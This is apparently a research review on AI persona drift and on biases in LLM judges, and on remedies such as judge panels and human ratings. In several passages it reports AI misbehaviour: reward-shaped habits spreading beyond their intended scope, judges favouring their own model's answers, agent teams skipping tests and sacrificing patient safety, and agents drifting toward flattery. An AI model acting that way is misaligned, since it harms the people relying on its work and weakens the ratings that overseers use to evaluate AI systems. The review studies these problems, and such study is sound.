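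Another of their tests more closely resembles a forum. The original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to continue after the prompt "Tell me more." It could copy the voice of the first answer. A classifier tried to identify the intended character from the continuation, with a score of 1 for perfect identification. After the first training stage alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. This suggests that training can make a character fairly resistant to text in another style, although the test covers a single reply and no rater rewarded the models for adopting that style. The method also works for malicious characters, so resistance doesn't show that a character is good.

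A model can also resist outside influence because it never takes on much of a character. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained on tasks with checkable answers perform consistently whatever persona the prompt gives them, but play the persona less expressively. Such an agent might ignore its neighbours and mostly ignore its persona file too, and its owner could mistake this for a strong character.

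When a developer rewards a trait in one character, the trait can also spread to characters that nobody was rating. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how far behaviour learned under one persona spreads to others, and the best-known case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that behaviours "stay neatly scoped" to the condition that produced them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins and gremlins more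 than GPT-5.4 did.

### Drift in long conversations and between models

Whether a character weakens over a long session depends partly on where it came from. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models stray from an assigned role within as few as eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions take up a shrinking share of the context window. They tend to return to their default manner, so a pirate character that exists only in a prompt may become more ordinary over time. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, models without an assigned role instead moved away from the default, as an ordinary assistant might in a philosophical discussion.

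*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on long working sessions, drawn from 57 real sessions with coding agents. The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to a neutral assistant's manner. After one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after the filler. Typically, a model named Python instead of saying it had no preferences.

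The drift away from a neutral manner appeared early in sessions and did not grow. Other sessions, even unrelated or shuffled ones, had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be working material in general. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the neutral manner in nearly every model. Some of its benefit came from interrupting the session, since an unrelated exchange restored the required output format just as well.

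Five judges from different companies disagreed about whether average drift across all 57 sessions was positive or negative. The scoring also assumes that a model in character has no preferences, which is only one view of what the character should be. OpenClaw's default persona file includes an instruction to have opinions, so an agent that followed it would count as having drifted. No one can judge whether a character has survived until its developer or owner has specified what it was.

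When different models talk to each other, some move toward the other's position much more than others do. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports 20-turn debates on controversial topics, first between copies of one model and then between different models. Each model ended at a characteristic position when it debated itself. When two different models debated, their final positions were on average 23.6% closer together than the positions they usually reached when debating themselves.

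The study scores how far each model moves toward its partner, from 0 if it ends where it normally would to 1 if it ends where its partner normally would. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Partners of Haiku began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku does, and partners of Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. Models also changed in ways unrelated to their partner, so the scores measure only part of the change. Models' opinions did not always change with their style. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout, while some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal ended up supporting it.

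Nobody rated these debates, so a style could spread in a mixed population even without ratings, because its model influences others and is hard to influence. A study of votes would have to run the same pairs of models with the votes hidden and subtract this effect.

### Which characters ratings would change

How much ratings matter should depend on how strongly an agent falls back on its own character. The formula for default habits gives a rough idea. Suppose every agent has the same intended character but writes in a rival persona 2% of the time, even when it sees only intended-character texts. Suppose also that higher ratings make each rival text 1.2 times as visible. The table shows how the intended character's long-run share of texts depends on how often agents return to it when they see only rival texts.

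| Return to the intended character | Share without ratings | Share when ratings favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 71% | 26% |
| 50% of the time | 96% | 95% |

In this example, ratings that ruin a weakly held character barely affect a strongly held one. The percentages are invented, and no study has measured them for a whole character. But if character training or frequent reminders raise the rate of return as much as the experiments suggest they might, they could protect a character even if the votes stayed the same. This applies to agents that read one another's posts, but when a developer uses the ratings to train the model, the ratings can change the rate of return itself.

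Ratings would put the most pressure on characters that do the opposite of what raters like. On Moltbook, posts of ten words or fewer rarely get a response and long ones usually do, so Oracle, which averages nine words, would gain by saying more. Explainer already writes at the length that usually gets a response. A strictly accurate sales assistant would face similar pressure to Oracle if its raters resembled the simulated customers in Moloch's Bargain, because small exaggerations could win it a few more comparisons.

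Whether an unusual character survives is harder to predict. LLM judges tend to prefer familiar text, which should count against it. Yet on Moltbook, agents whose posts differed more from other agents' posts tended to receive more replies, relative to the norm for their community and week (rank correlation 0.33). This result measures replies rather than upvotes, and the owners of distinctive agents may put more work into their agents. Still, if agents or their owners respond to attention, standing out may help on a forum even though judges penalise it when comparing two answers.

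Some characters are meant to change. Mirror was instructed to reflect the energy and language of whoever it was talking to, and its file described adapting its tone as "fluency". In a community of mystics, a faithful Mirror would sound like a mystic. An embedding of its posts would show drift even though it was following its instructions. Its owner can instead check whether it kept to the limits in its file, which were never to flatter and not to lose its own perspective. A character defined by limits or values may survive even when almost every visible feature of its style changes.

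Peer raters can also favour the character a developer intended. Some LLM judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did, so they may help a developer who wants a cautious model. The ratings would then seem to have no effect, because the model's character would stay the same. But neither the developer nor an outside observer could tell whether training or peer approval was keeping it stable, and if it was approval, the character could change when the raters did.

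Raters may also favor more of a trait than the developer wants. The reward for playfulness suited OpenAI's Nerdy personality until the model's mentions of goblins multiplied. A rater that always picks the more cautious of two answers will keep doing so after the model has become too cautious to be useful. Agreement about the direction of a trait therefore protects a character only if the rater can also recognize when the model has enough of it.

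## Changing the rating rule

Developers and site operators can also change the ratings themselves. In the earlier model, persona A gains on persona B when a + γ(2p − 1) is positive, where a is the gap in general appeal, γ is the own-model premium and p is the share of raters built on A's model. Debiasing a rater changes a or γ, and choosing a different panel changes p. Redesigning a feed changes how many copies a rating produces, and adding human material changes the material available to copy. Most of the evidence comes from judges that compare answers, so applying it to personas is largely extrapolation.

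### Correcting a judge's taste

Length control tries to remove the part of a that comes from a liking for longer or more elaborate answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that a judge's comparisons alone cannot supply the correction. In the usual statistical model, the log-odds that a judge picks answer 1 over answer 2 are

(q₁ − q₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + position effect

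Here q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is how much the judge favors elaboration. Suppose elaborate answers score one unit higher. They may be one unit better (c = 0), or no better but favored by the judge (c = 1). Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. Any correction therefore requires an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated.

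The table shows the results when that assumption was right and when it was wrong. For LLMBar, the score is agreement with the test's known better answers. For SummEval and Nectar, it is the share of the best texts that the method found.

| Test | Role of length | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | Misleads the judge | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, "Manual" pairs | Misleads the judge | 0.63 | 0.80 |
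| LLMBar, natural pairs | Matches people's preferences | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval (summaries) | Goes with quality | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | Goes with quality | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar gains somewhat overstate how well the correction works, because the researchers used the known answers to fit it. The losses on the last two tests show the main risk of removing a style preference, which is that the style can be correlated with quality. Longer summaries in SummEval tended to be better, so correcting for length also removed some of the information about quality.

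Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ratings agree with them at least as well as the raw ratings do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40, it allowed a helpful one only 59% of the time, and collecting them cost about ten times as much as the cheap judge's entire evaluation.

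The other remedy is to show the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content, so that quality cancels out of the comparison and leaves c. Judges could likewise compare each answer in two personas' voices. This would measure how much of a comes from the voice, but a developer who wants a warm assistant might still count warmth as quality.

A developer can also hide the voice by rewriting all answers in one style before the judge sees them. This lowers γ and removes the part of a that comes from style. When Chen and colleagues did this, Llama 3.1 70B's self-preference fell from 3.3 points to 1.4, a drop proportionally similar to the smaller Llama's. Rewriting takes an extra model call per answer, and the judge can no longer reward a voice that the developer wants. Stated values would still affect the rating because they are part of the content. A forum that used this method should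 still publish the original posts, or every agent would learn the rewriter's voice.

Telling a judge to ignore style takes less work, but it can make the judge less discerning. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added citation-style formatting to answers without changing their substance. GPT-5.5 chose the formatted version in 85.8% of pairs from one set of questions. In another test, it chose a slightly worse answer with citations 50.5% of the time, and strict instructions to ignore citations cut this to zero.

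Stricter instructions also led judges to declare ties between answers that people could tell apart, such as two correct answers, one of which skipped a reasoning step. Judges still told right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy, so a developer who tested only clear errors would not notice the extra ties. When one call removed the citations and a second judged what remained, the judge picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases, but this required twice as many calls.

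Other changes to the prompt have helped only partly. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step analysis lowered the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. If there were no ties, 0.60 would mean that Gemini still chose Markdown 80% of the time.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges compare answers one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. A cut of that size would lower γ from 0.148 to 0.101. With a = 0.05, persona A could then spread once it made up a quarter of the population, rather than a third.

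### Panels and consensus

A panel can cancel the own-model premium without making any judge less biased. If half the judges share A's model and half share B's, p is ½ and the term γ(2p − 1) is zero. In the earlier example, a single judge built on B's model put A 0.098 behind, but a panel with one judge built on each model would put A 0.05 ahead. The panel leaves a unchanged, because a measures the preferences all the judges share. If they all prefer confident prose, their average rating will still favor it.

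Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel of four families and panels in which one judge was related to one of the two competitors. Even a balanced panel cancels the family premiums completely only if they are equal. With one judge from each family, the 8.4-point premium for Gemma answers shrinks to 2.1 and the 3.4-point premium for Llama answers to 0.85, which leaves Gemma about a point ahead. A model with no relative on the panel gets no premium.

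Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges amount to 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave 1.9. Panels of people reached an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question.

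The result was similar when judges chose between chatbot answers, but Kohli did not test preferences for style. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the Markdown preference, but it also made the nine judges' errors more alike, which lowered their total to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. Each added judge also requires another call, and five judges provided 90% as much independence as nine.

One statistical correction adjusts each judge toward the panel's consensus. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. A small neural network measures how closely each answer resembles the judge's own and adjusts how far the verdict moves the ratings. The researchers train the network without human labels to bring the judges' ratings closer together.

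Before the UDA correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In the model, UDA lowers γ, but there is no reason to expect it to lower a. Zhang and colleagues warn that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share, and that it may make an unusually accurate judge less accurate by pulling its ratings towards those of the other judges.

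Gold-standard comparisons have the same weakness if the standard consists of other models. Chen and colleagues' three-model panel agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs of answers. Comparing a judge with such a panel can show how far the judge departs from other models, but not a preference that all of them share.

### Why mutual critique did not reliably help

Agents can also criticise one another's work before anyone accepts it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals that could not both be met: catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

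Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With the Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. The researchers then required a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager to approve each part of the program. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

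Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm or fix the harm they noticed. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap from 24 points to 4. But this analysis did not include the review arrangements, so it explains less directly why critique failed to help. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

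The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. This raised treatment costs, because safety conflicted with keeping those costs low. A group of raters could similarly make one member responsible for checking outputs against a written description of the intended character. This would be a new use of the method, since no agent in these teams voted on a persona. In the mathematical model, adding reviewers that run on the same AI model as the writer changes neither a nor γ, so we have little reason to expect their approval to correct a taste they share with the writer.

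### Changing what agents see

Hiding vote counts should bring the conformity exponent f closer to 1, its value under neutral copying. Hiding names and karma should remove the extra weight that prestige gives some authors.

None of the Moltbook studies tested either change. The evidence on votes comes from a platform for people, where a single random upvote led to more upvotes, and from simulated groups of agents, which followed visible majorities on matters of opinion. Hiding votes would therefore probably matter most for statements of values.

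Hiding the counts would deprive agents of a quick way to avoid spam and find reliable authors, and it would achieve little if the feed still put the most upvoted posts first. When such cues must stay visible, a developer can warn the judge about them. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares warnings with a slower method, in which the judge or a separately trained critic checks the first verdict for bias, and then the judge decides again.

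To remove the effect of order, developers often ask a judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of calls and can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar pairs where one answer was clearly better, the rule lowered agreement with the known answer by 1.5 to 11.1 points across Soumik's five judges. Showing each pair once, in random order, avoids the extra ties and cancels the position effect on average, but position may still make any single verdict wrong.

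Filling some of a feed's slots at random weakens the link between ratings and copies. Suppose half the slots go to random posts and the rest go to posts in proportion to their ratings. A 1.2-fold rating advantage then has the effect of a roughly 1.1-fold one, and a persona needs 49 rounds instead of 26 to grow from 1% to 50%. But random slots would show agents more junk, such as Moltbook's automated token messages.

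Operators can also show agents a smaller proportion of recent posts. If agents copied from the last 300 posts instead of the last 30, the share of a persona with half the posts would typically drift by three percentage points a round instead of nine. An agent that posted heavily during a quiet hour would also have less influence. But useful news would be harder to find, and showing agents fewer posts overall would make drift stronger. Splitting agents into small groups slows the spread of good ideas, but it can preserve differences between groups, as in the simulation where stories converged more slowly when agents read only their neighbours' work.

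### Human ratings and human material

Human ratings can change a itself, because people do not share all of the models' tastes. In the study of AI–AI bias, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 89% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. At those rates, people would have to make about 74% of the choices for the two kinds of description to be chosen equally often. The 36% figure is rough, but a few human ratings in a large pool probably would not cancel a strong taste that the models share.

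That much human rating is expensive. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. It may be more practical to use people as a check, as in the rule that applies a length correction only if it agrees with trusted verdicts. People also have biases, and some eagerly spread chatbot personas that claimed to be awakening.

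A fixed share of human text in training limits how far a preferred persona can spread. Among agents that copy one another, human text also introduces variants that no agent would have written. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* cites an experiment with 879 people and GPT-4o in which AI-only networks started out creative but lost diversity over time, while networks that mixed people and AI stayed creative and were the most diverse.

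The study's own evidence comes from Moltbook. The researchers ranked regularly active agents by how varied their output was and how much it differed from other agents', using 13.5 million posts and comments from 27 January to 15 June 2026. They then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 of the 285 they contacted. They chose interviewees to include both highly novel and more typical agents, but surveyed only owners whose agents stood out from others.

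Owners of agents with varied output did not adjust their agents significantly more often than other owners did, but 69% of them had originality among their main criteria, compared with 39% of the others. In their latest change, 39% had altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the other owners, who more often changed the agent's stored memory. One interviewee, whose agent drew on theology and slug biology, advised other owners to "feed it something that is not about AI".

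In communities with more novel agents, the other agents' posts were also slightly more varied. When the share of novel agents rose from 2.5% to 6%, the diversity of the other agents' posts was about 1.2% higher.

These findings are associations, and the researchers chose owners partly by the outcome they wanted to explain. All 11 interviewees were men, mostly with technical backgrounds, and some owners may have written posts themselves. The study also measured novelty, which can conflict with keeping a consistent character. An agent whose owner keeps supplying new books may stay interesting while drifting from its original purpose. Most of the surveyed owners kept adjusting their agents, so the work also takes continuing attention.
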